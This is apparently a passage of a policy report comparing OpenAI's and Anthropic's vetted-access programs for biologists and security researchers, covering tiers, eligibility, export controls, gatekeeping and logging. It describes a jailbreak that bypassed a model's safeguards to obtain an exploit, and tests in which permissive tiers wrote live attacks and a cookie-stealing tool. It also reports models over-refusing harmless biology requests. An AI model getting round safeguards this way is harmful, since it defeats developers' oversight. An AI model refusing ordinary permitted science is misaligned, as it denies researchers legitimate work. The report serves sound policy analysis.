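OpenAI's Special Access Program requires a service agreement, which the virologist's university and the company may not have. If the university has one, someone there can ask its account representative for an application, and OpenAI will review the university's biosafety and security controls and what the virologist wants to do. The company can apply the same way if it is already a customer. If approved, both get more detailed answers. The virologist has more reason to worry about the limit that remains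 after approval, because growing and altering a respiratory virus is closer to what OpenAI wants to keep blocked than designing a protein that sticks to a tumour.

Trusted Access for Biology Research doesn't require an earlier contract, but someone with authority over the organisation must sign the application. The virologist probably can't sign for her university, so she will need its research office or legal department, which will have to consider the indemnity and name someone to oversee access. Universities usually have misconduct policies, so that requirement should be easy to meet. The company's chief executive can decide to apply the same afternoon, but a firm of 40 people may never have separated privileged roles or appointed anyone to watch for insider threats. OpenAI's list of approved uses includes both vaccine and therapeutic development. Each applicant would get a general OpenAI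 model for the work in its application, probably with fewer refusals.

The company is a natural candidate for GPT-Rosalind. It has a fixed group of users and a commercial drug program, like OpenAI's existing customers, and OpenAI built the model partly for protein work like the company's. It would pay the published price. The virologist's university can also apply, since the model is now available outside the United States, but it has to show that it can restrict access to approved people. She would get a model that is better at biology and experimental planning, but she might have to ask it to find out whether it would help her weaken this particular virus.

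She may get sponsored access through Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI wants the first participants' work to support medical countermeasures such as vaccines, among other goals, and it accepts academic teams from anywhere. Her application would be stronger if she were building something other groups could use, such as a tool that predicts which weakened strains are stable, than if she asked for help with a single vaccine. The company has no case for sponsored access here because its tumour protein is unrelated to epidemics.

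The company and the virologist can both apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program because their organisations do biomedical research. In early September Anthropic was inviting only selected US organisations, so the virologist would probably have been ineligible. The November invitation did not mention nationality, but a Canadian university may still be turned down. If Anthropic approves them, both use Mythos 5.2 for the requests that Fable sent to Opus 5. If reports of separate standard and high-risk grants are right, the company might need only a standard grant for its team, while the virologist's project could need a high-risk one.

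The virologist gains most from a program that loosens safeguards, because public models block her questions. Her options are Anthropic's program and OpenAI's two programs for general models. The company can benefit from looser safeguards or from a better model, so it has good reason to apply for both Mythos 5.2 and GPT-Rosalind and compare them on its own proteins, though each application takes staff time. OpenAI gives no decision time in its descriptions of its four programs, so an applicant with a grant deadline would be wise to apply early.

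### The programs compared

The dates show when each row's terms were current. The table includes the last row because scientists may mistake it for a route to the fuller version.

| Program | What approval unlocks | What stays blocked or off limits | Who may apply | How to apply | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | More detailed answers on dual-use questions | Weaponization and other acute risks | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | Through the account representative | July 2026 |
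| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | General models for approved biology work, probably with fewer refusals | Any use outside the approved application; blocked subjects not itemised | Organisations whose biology purpose fits their mission and which have insider controls | Public form, signed by someone with authority | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | A specialised life sciences model | Biological misuse; blocked subjects not itemised | Eligible organisations worldwide | Online request, then a qualification and safety review | 28 November 2026 |
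| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and launch support | Same model as the row above | Teams worldwide that build defensive tools; a separate route for selected US government and allied partners | Application for sponsorship, or a government access request | 29 May 2026 |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 with looser biology safeguards | Help with hacking, and the most dangerous biology | Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research | Application to Anthropic | 17 November 2026 |
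| Anthropic: Claude team plan for scientists | Free or discounted seats, with no safeguard loosened | Professional biology and drug-development queries on Fable | Laboratory heads at academic or non-profit institutions | Verification form | August 2026 |

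## How do the programs for cyber defenders work?

Biologists who want a fuller version normally have to apply through an employer, but security researchers have been able to apply on their own since February 2026. That month OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals prove their identity through an automated online check. Two months later, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it chose and kept it from the public. There were about 40 of these organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. By the end of the year, both companies were taking applications and sorting applicants into tiers.

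### OpenAI's tiers

At the February launch, people who passed the identity check could use OpenAI's ordinary models for security work with fewer interruptions, and a few partner organisations could use more permissive ones. By April, companies could ask an OpenAI representative for team-wide access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. When some partners complained that the models still refused dual-use questions, OpenAI responded by adding higher tiers that unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber.

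In May OpenAI showed what each level does, using a known vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The user asked for a working exploit to check that a repair had worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that looks for outdated versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to attack a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, wrote the live attack and tested it on the local server. The published exchange did not establish who owned the live server, so the safeguard was OpenAI's earlier vetting of the customer.

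OpenAI introduced its security products under the name Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 10 August it divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tests how much the tiers differ. The models were given advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol has itself learned to refuse such requests, so nearly all the gain came from permissive fine-tuning. But OpenAI wrote the test and aimed it at the riskiest work, so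 the figures don't show how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends it.

One of OpenAI's examples from August is a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so a thief would want this tool. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards still blocked for approved users. But testers whom a company hires to imitate a thief need the same technique. At this level, the developer has little basis for deciding which requests to allow, other than whether the user has permission.

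In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released Astra in September but did not give everyone equal access to all of its security abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Blue customers got Astra with the same safeguards as the public, so they had to choose between OpenAI's strongest general model and an older one that refused less.

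The table gives the terms on OpenAI's help page as of 30 November 2026.

| Level | Who may have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with access to the model | Secure code review, threat modelling and patching, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
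| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models, for penetration testing and vulnerability research |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Some Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

The one exception is for Blue users inside an organisation that also has Red approval, who can get fewer refusals on Astra and the 6.1 models. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had said it was working on extending looser Astra safeguards to Blue customers in general.

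*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and offered it first to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to the company's statement in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. So customers in the top tier now get a more capable model as well as one that refuses less. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which matters more when nearly every request is allowed.

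An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass the identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that the account holder is present. OpenAI then considers the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals, but by November only organisations could apply for Red.

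After approval, the standard safeguards stay in place until an administrator enables Daybreak for a person or project and the user turns it on for a request. An analyst can therefore write ordinary software under those safeguards and turn Daybreak on to take apart a virus, which leaves fewer chances for an accident or a hijacked session to do harm.

Some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Those models are weaker, but they never refuse requests. The complaint has some merit for Blue customers, who since September have not had looser safeguards on the strongest models.

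### Anthropic's route from invitation to application

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with partners that included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic later explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need very robust safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

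Security teams that Anthropic had not chosen could apply separately to the original Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. The security company ArmorCode, which wanted to study how separate vulnerabilities combine into larger risks, was accepted (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, teams outside Glasswing could use the company's strongest model or get looser safeguards, but not both.

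Anthropic closed that gap slowly. In June Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was preparing a standard program for Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. On 21 August Anthropic let Claude Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also planned to widen the verification program, first to more dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet and then to Mythos.

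On 1 September Anthropic also changed the limits for the public, letting Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. In October its help page *Cyber Verification Program* said that users could have the public models look for flaws in the users' own source code and help patch known ones. It warned that safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, which means testing whether a flaw can be used to break in.

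A company can therefore scan its code without any vetting and get a long list of possible flaws. It may then need vetted access to learn which of them an intruder could use, and so which to repair first. The rule hinders an attacker more than the company, because an attacker can't break in with only a list of flaws. But the attacker can take the list to another company's model and ask it for exploits.

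On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the verification program, which now covers its strongest models and has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members moved to the top tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood on 2 December 2026.

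| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, and finding out which vulnerabilities are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but demand was causing delays |
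| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The same kinds of test on those systems, and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic prohibits some activities in each, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

Anthropic tested the access tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

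The lowest tier is therefore of little use to someone who wants to run a whole attack, as Anthropic intended. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access interrupts the work it is meant to allow. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be refused or blocked on permitted tasks while it refines the safeguards.

Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID, describe their security work and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite an industry accreditation or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent sample of client work with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check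 on a third-party website and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

A firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's own staff run the model and hand over finished work. It also accepts defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. As of 2 December it was not taking applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

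The US government takes part mainly through the companies' programs. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, and OpenAI has a separate application for government bodies. In a 2026 memo, President Trump also told national security agencies to create a partnership with leading AI companies by October, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The partnership is meant to share threat intelligence, attack AI systems in joint tests and help secure them. The tasks Axios lists don't include deciding which private defenders may use a model.

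### Broad verification or a chosen group?

In April the two companies gave opposite reasons for their designs. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company also argued that defenders could not wait for a single future threshold, because attackers were already experimenting with AI and people were getting stronger results from existing models by using more computing power.

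Anthropic's case for limiting access was that every additional user added risk if Mythos could find and exploit flaws faster than most people could repair them and no safeguard could reliably separate good uses from bad. A small group could still help many people, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the repair. A small hospital that runs old software would not have been in the group and might not install the update. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, the think tank that had proposed differential access, describes Glasswing as a differential access program limited to a few major technology companies.

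The two companies were also deciding about different products. OpenAI was offering a variant of a model that the public already had, whereas Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. Once OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold, it too kept looser safeguards for a smaller group, and it chose the first users of GPT-6 Cyber one organisation at a time. Anthropic opened applications to individuals after building safeguards that it trusted for a public release. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing selective access as a strategy on which both companies were converging.

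By the start of December, the two companies' positions had partly reversed. An independent researcher who passed Anthropic's checks could use its strongest model, Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards for defensive work. On Daybreak Blue, the same researcher could use OpenAI's strongest general models, but with the same safeguards as the public. Each company's view of how dangerous its newest model was, and its trust in its safeguards, explain these choices better than the principles it announced in April.

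Broad verification can let some misuse through, and OpenAI says on its application form for organisations that it does not expect its measures to prevent all of it. Limiting access to a chosen group leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to steal, but some of them belong to the companies with the most valuable systems to break into.

### What carries over to biology

Programs for biologists can copy several parts of these designs. Anthropic publishes the kinds of work that each cybersecurity tier unlocks, and a similar list would give biologists information that OpenAI doesn't provide before they apply. Switches that an administrator sets for each project and limits on the number of users would work the same way in a laboratory as in a security team. Anthropic's rules for products also suggest that if a company built a protein design service whose customers never prompt the model, the model's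 developer could vet the company without vetting every customer.

The case for giving defenders early access is harder to apply to biology. A defender who finds a software vulnerability first can fix it, and exploits for it then fail against everyone who has updated. When a biologist learns how a virus might escape immunity, someone still has to design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, which would take more than three months even if the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations met its 100-day target. Until people have that vaccine, published instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain useful to an attacker.

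Even in software, repair is slower than assumed in the argument for giving defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Figures in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* suggest that developers had released about one patch for every 15 flaws found, although one patch can fix several flaws. If defenders fall this far behind even with the strongest models and the power to change their own code, a head start in biology should help even less, except with work that people can finish before an outbreak.

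Security programs can also ask applicants to show that they control a system or have permission to test it. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants who use Claude through some cloud providers run a command that proves they administer the account. Biology has no equivalent proof. A biosafety committee can approve work in its own laboratory, but it cannot consent for the people outside who would be exposed if a virus escaped. Even in security, proof of ownership doesn't rule out misuse, because an exploit that someone writes to test their own server will also work on a stranger's unpatched one.

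Security researchers can show a public record of handling dangerous knowledge well, since a CVE credit usually means that someone found a flaw and it reached the public catalogue through an established process. A virologist's publications are good evidence of skill but much weaker evidence of restraint. Vetting through institutions suits biology better, however. An independent security researcher may need only a computer, so a program that admitted only organisations would exclude useful people. The institutional vouching that Feldman and colleagues proposed would turn away fewer legitimate biologists, because most work with dangerous pathogens already requires a laboratory.

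Some biological defences, like software, can be updated before an attack. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA and takes part in OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, could use early access to a new model to find designs that its screening misses, then update its software before an attacker places an order. A developer that wants its biology program to work like Glasswing has the strongest reason to admit groups like this first.

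## Who is left out, and who decides?

As of late November 2026, a biologist with no employer, or whose employer won't apply for a fuller version, usually gets the public model. Nationality and location have mattered too, most of all in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models.

### Scientists who pay for their own accounts

In August 2026 a biomedical researcher in Brazil left OpenAI's Codex working overnight on a research task with a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a warning about risky biological research, with a suggestion that eligible researchers apply for trusted access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer OpenAI allowed and got the same warning. Their complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, is about both the block and who can get past it. They wrote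 that scientists in Brazil already have less access to computing, software and laboratory reagents, and that AI tools could reduce this disadvantage but broad restrictions on biology could add to it.

Others in the thread had an employer but couldn't apply through it. A virologist in Taiwan paid for a personal account because the university had no budget for OpenAI's services, and so had no institutional account to apply from. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, whose department paid for a personal account, found no way to apply as an individual.

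Nobody has checked these stories or the prompts behind them, and people who have had no trouble rarely post, so the thread can't show how common the problem is. But the posters are right that OpenAI's rules for biology exclude individuals.

Some of the people left out shouldn't need vetting. OpenAI blocked the Taiwanese virologist's question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates in them. Another user couldn't get a finished manuscript spell-checked. If they described their requests accurately, these were false positives, yet OpenAI's warning directs such users to the same program as scientists who need help with dual-use work.

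Small organisations can apply, but applying is a bigger burden for them, because meeting OpenAI's conditions on insider controls and liability takes about as much work for four users as for four hundred.

Anthropic has offered one way round the need for a large organisation. In July 2026 it invited applications for grants of Claude credits for research on rare diseases, and said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. The credits were for Opus and other generally available models approved for biology, so an exemption would not have given a laboratory access to Mythos. The call covered only rare diseases and closed on 2 August. Rejected applicants had little recourse, because Anthropic's published rules for its AI for Science credits make every judging decision final.

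### US organisations first

Scientists outside the United States have often had to wait. GPT-Rosalind's general program opened to their applications nearly five months after it opened to American companies, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations.

Anthropic had not always started with US organisations. Before it launched Mythos 5 in June, it had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Also in June, the US government took an interest in who was using the models.

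### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed an individually approved licence to transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, 2026). The restriction also applied inside the United States, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. It therefore covered a French scientist in Boston on a temporary visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

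The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Late that evening, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's security team had taken the matter to the White House, according to press reports summarised by InfoQ (2026).

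Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also objected in principle to recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It believes every current safeguard has narrow jailbreaks, and that the same standard would therefore stop all developers from releasing new models.

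The Amazon report was about hacking, but the order also cut off people who used Fable for physics or history. Biologists lost less than most, because Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology queries at the time.

The public knows the order's legal basis only second-hand. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June to Lutnick, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote that they understood he had used an "is informed" letter. This is a notice that one company needs a licence, and the department can send it without making a rule for the whole industry. The provision they named deals with the risk that a technology will serve a foreign country's military intelligence. They asked what evidence the department had of that risk, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what criteria it would use to restore access,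 and who in the administration would decide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* describes an open letter of 14 June in which more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for judging AI risks.

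Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown on 26 June. His letter said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. A foreign scientist's access to Mythos therefore depended on whether the government had approved their employer. The State of AI reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to bring back the licence requirement.

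On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved each customer individually.

The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Enterprise AI World, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

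Only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on extending the model to other American and foreign partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the fuller version after their legal control ended.

A vetted program that checks identity documents could comply with a future nationality ban by excluding foreign scientists while still serving Americans. Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone because it did not know who its users were. A ban on a vetted program would therefore cause less disruption and might meet less opposition. A government can also order narrower exclusions when a developer knows more about its users.

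### The government's part in the biology program

Anthropic has said little about its partnership with the US government on the program for life scientists. It announced the partnership on 27 August without naming an agency or saying whether officials helped write the criteria, choose the participants or test the safeguards. When it released Mythos 5.1 a few days later, it again called the program a joint development.

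The company is clearer about its security program, where it and the government jointly review every application for the highest tier. It has not described a similar review for biologists. In June it published more general commitments to give designated officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside government testers, and tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

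Anthropic listed the agencies it worked with on AI security last spring, including the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the White House science and cyber offices, and national security agencies. The list did not include a health or research agency such as the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American biomedical research and already manages controlled access to genomic data. The list concerned a presidential order on AI, not the biology program, so health officials may have joined later. If they didn't, nobody in the partnership was responsible for representing scientists.

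The June episode may explain why the biology program began with US organisations, since the government had approved Mythos 5 for American partners first. The only evidence for this is the sequence of events. OpenAI had also started GPT-Rosalind in the United States, two months before the Commerce Department acted, so a developer can choose to start there without a government order.

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration on 3 August to name the officials who decide on access to advanced models, and to give the legal authority for any change to a model that officials had requested from a company "formally or informally". Executive Order 14409, signed in June, provides for government review of new models before release, but participation is voluntary. The senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a law instead.

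They also worried that people who lose access will go elsewhere, noting that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They added that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim investigated with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. The Taiwanese virologist was also thinking of switching to another company's service. Once an excluded scientist switches, the American developer can no longer monitor that scientist's work.

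### The gatekeeper has its own laboratory

A biotech company that wants Mythos has to tell Anthropic how it intends to use the model. In June, Anthropic announced that it would start its own drug programs, limited to research before human trials. It has bought the startup Coefficient Bio to help build drug development tools and has set up a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery but declined to explain further.

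Anthropic's board also includes the head of a company that competes with many possible applicants. *The Briefing*, the program for Anthropic's June event, lists Vas Narasimhan as a board member and as chief executive of Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. A small firm competing with Novartis might reasonably ask who sees its application.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company is "not competing" with companies whose business is bringing drugs to market. It is focusing on needs that the industry would not address, and it is not running clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition. It also keeps customers' data from view, according to the report.

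The separation, if it works, answers the worry that Anthropic will learn from a customer's drug program. It doesn't deal with admission, where the company could favour its own interests by rejecting a competitor or taking months over its application, without looking at any customer's data. The limit on clinical trials is also temporary and doesn't cover early research, when scientists choose a target and design a molecule, and where Mythos is most useful.

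The groups whose work is most likely to overlap with Anthropic's may be universities and small non-profits rather than drug companies. Kauderer-Abrams said in June that Anthropic would work in areas that traditional companies don't find financially attractive. Universities and small non-profits do much of the existing work on diseases in those areas, and some of them apply to Anthropic for credits and classifier exemptions. They might welcome another group working on a neglected disease, but they would still be showing Anthropic their unpublished plans.

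The Reuters report gives no sign that Anthropic has refused or delayed a rival, and the company has a strong commercial reason not to. It sells to Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk, and would lose business if drug companies stopped trusting it. This incentive protects a large customer better than a five-person startup, which has less to spend and could not easily find out why its application had stalled.

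Alphabet has a similar conflict of interest because it owns both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs. Either company could keep its drug researchers from seeing or reviewing applications, and publish its response times for drug developers and for other applicants. Letting someone else vet the scientists would be a stronger remedy.

### Universities and individual credentials

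Feldman and colleagues propose institutional vouching, which would give universities part of the decision. Universities have no stake in the developer's drug programs and know things about their staff that a company can't easily learn. But a university benefits from the grants and papers its scientists bring in, so it has a reason to approve them. The proposal would not help an independent scholar, and it would help the Taiwanese virologist only if the university agreed to do the paperwork for a service it doesn't buy.

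The American doctoral student suggested on OpenAI's forum that the company verify individuals once a year. Applicants would pass a background check, complete a questionnaire, show transcripts or grant numbers, and let OpenAI look up their publications automatically. OpenAI already vets individuals for its security program, so it could do something similar for biologists. The student admitted that background checks would be easiest for US citizens, and the publication check would favour established researchers over new ones. OpenAI would still decide who gets access.

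An independent body could check each scientist once and issue a credential that every developer accepts. Bloomfield and colleagues want each user's identity accredited before they can work with certain data on dangerous viruses, and Anthropic already accepts industry accreditation as evidence from security-testing firms. A shared credential for biologists would save a laboratory from proving the same facts to OpenAI and Anthropic separately. Scientists could also keep the credential when they change jobs, and prove their identity and training without showing a competitor their research plans.

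Someone would have to pay for such a body and accept responsibility for its mistakes. A forged credential could open every developer's fuller version at once, whereas today an attacker has to get past each company's checks. If the body relied on publications and institutional references, it would exclude many of the same people as the present programs do. It could certify only the person, so someone would still have to decide whether each project is safe, and a developer that made that decision would have to see the plans.

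### Government licences and a right to appeal

The strongest alternative to a developer's judgment is a government licence. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent legal process based on technical facts. Other members of the U.S. House of Representatives have asked the national cyber director to bring agencies and companies together on a plan that would, among other things, widen controlled access for trusted defenders. The government would then help widen access as well as restrict it, though the request concerns software security rather than biology.

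A licensing law would need a standard for when a problem is serious enough to act on. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attack would still need and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the first score would have been low, because weaker models could do the same thing. Officials could use such a scale to explain a decision or to see that they were overreacting. But it would also apply to the companies drafting it.

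The main weakness of a national licence is that a government answers to its own citizens, and public criteria would not change that. American scientists who lose access can complain to Congress, but a virologist in Taiwan or São Paulo has no representative there, and officials in Washington have little to gain from deciding in the virologist's favour. The senators did ask how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who pose no threat, but mainly because they feared that allies would turn to Chinese models.

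The senators also asked for notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines, and reconsideration or appeal. These rights would belong to the AI companies, so they would have helped Anthropic in June but would not help a scientist whom Anthropic rejects.

Developers could give rejected applicants similar rights, starting with a written reason, a deadline and a second reviewer who didn't make the first decision. An applicant who is told that a biosafety document was missing can supply it and apply again. But telling applicants which pathogen or technique raised suspicion would let any attackers among them leave it out of the next application. A developer could therefore tell every applicant about problems with paperwork, and show the security reasons only to an outside reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

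## What must vetted users accept in logging, audit and revocation?

Scientists who get the fuller version accept closer supervision in return for fewer blocks. The developer logs their work, checks it for signs of misuse and can withdraw their access. Anthropic has described these conditions in detail for security specialists but only briefly for biologists, so its security program is often the best guide to what a virologist might have to accept.

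### What the applicant promises

When Anthropic approves a security applicant, it loosens the safeguards only for the uses that the applicant described. It reserves the right to narrow or revoke this change if the user's activity falls outside those uses, according to *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that its recipient posted online. The approval also covers only one account, so a tester who signs in through a personal workspace will still face the usual blocks.

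OpenAI likewise holds each biology customer to its approved application. If a customer fails to report a change to anything in the application, OpenAI treats this as a material breach of both the biology terms and the customer's main contract. A laboratory that forgets to update its application could therefore cause trouble for the rest of its university.

A declaration of research purpose is most useful for monitoring when it is specific. "Vaccine research" covers much of what a virologist does, so a reviewer would find few requests that clearly fell outside it. A project on antibodies against one named virus gives the reviewer something to compare requests against. Declarations can also be false. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user who claimed to work for a US defence manufacturer but who, Anthropic concluded, was connected to a Chinese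 one. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, users in the report's five biology cases got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

Approved organisations must also protect their accounts. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic required security teams in its lowest tier to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and to replace their API keys, the passwords that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, these teams may no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks.

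Organisations vouch for most of these controls themselves, but Anthropic enforces some automatically. If an organisation in a higher tier adds more users than its limit allows, all its workspaces lose access to the looser safeguards until it removes the extra users.

Anthropic has not published a similar list for life scientists. If it required them to meet the controls in its higher security tiers, many university laboratories would struggle to comply.

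### Thirty days of stored prompts

Since 9 June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule covers Fable as well as Mythos, so vetted biologists and ordinary business customers start from the same default. The company already kept conversations from its consumer plans, and the new rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention. These organisations can turn on storage for one workspace and leave the others unchanged.

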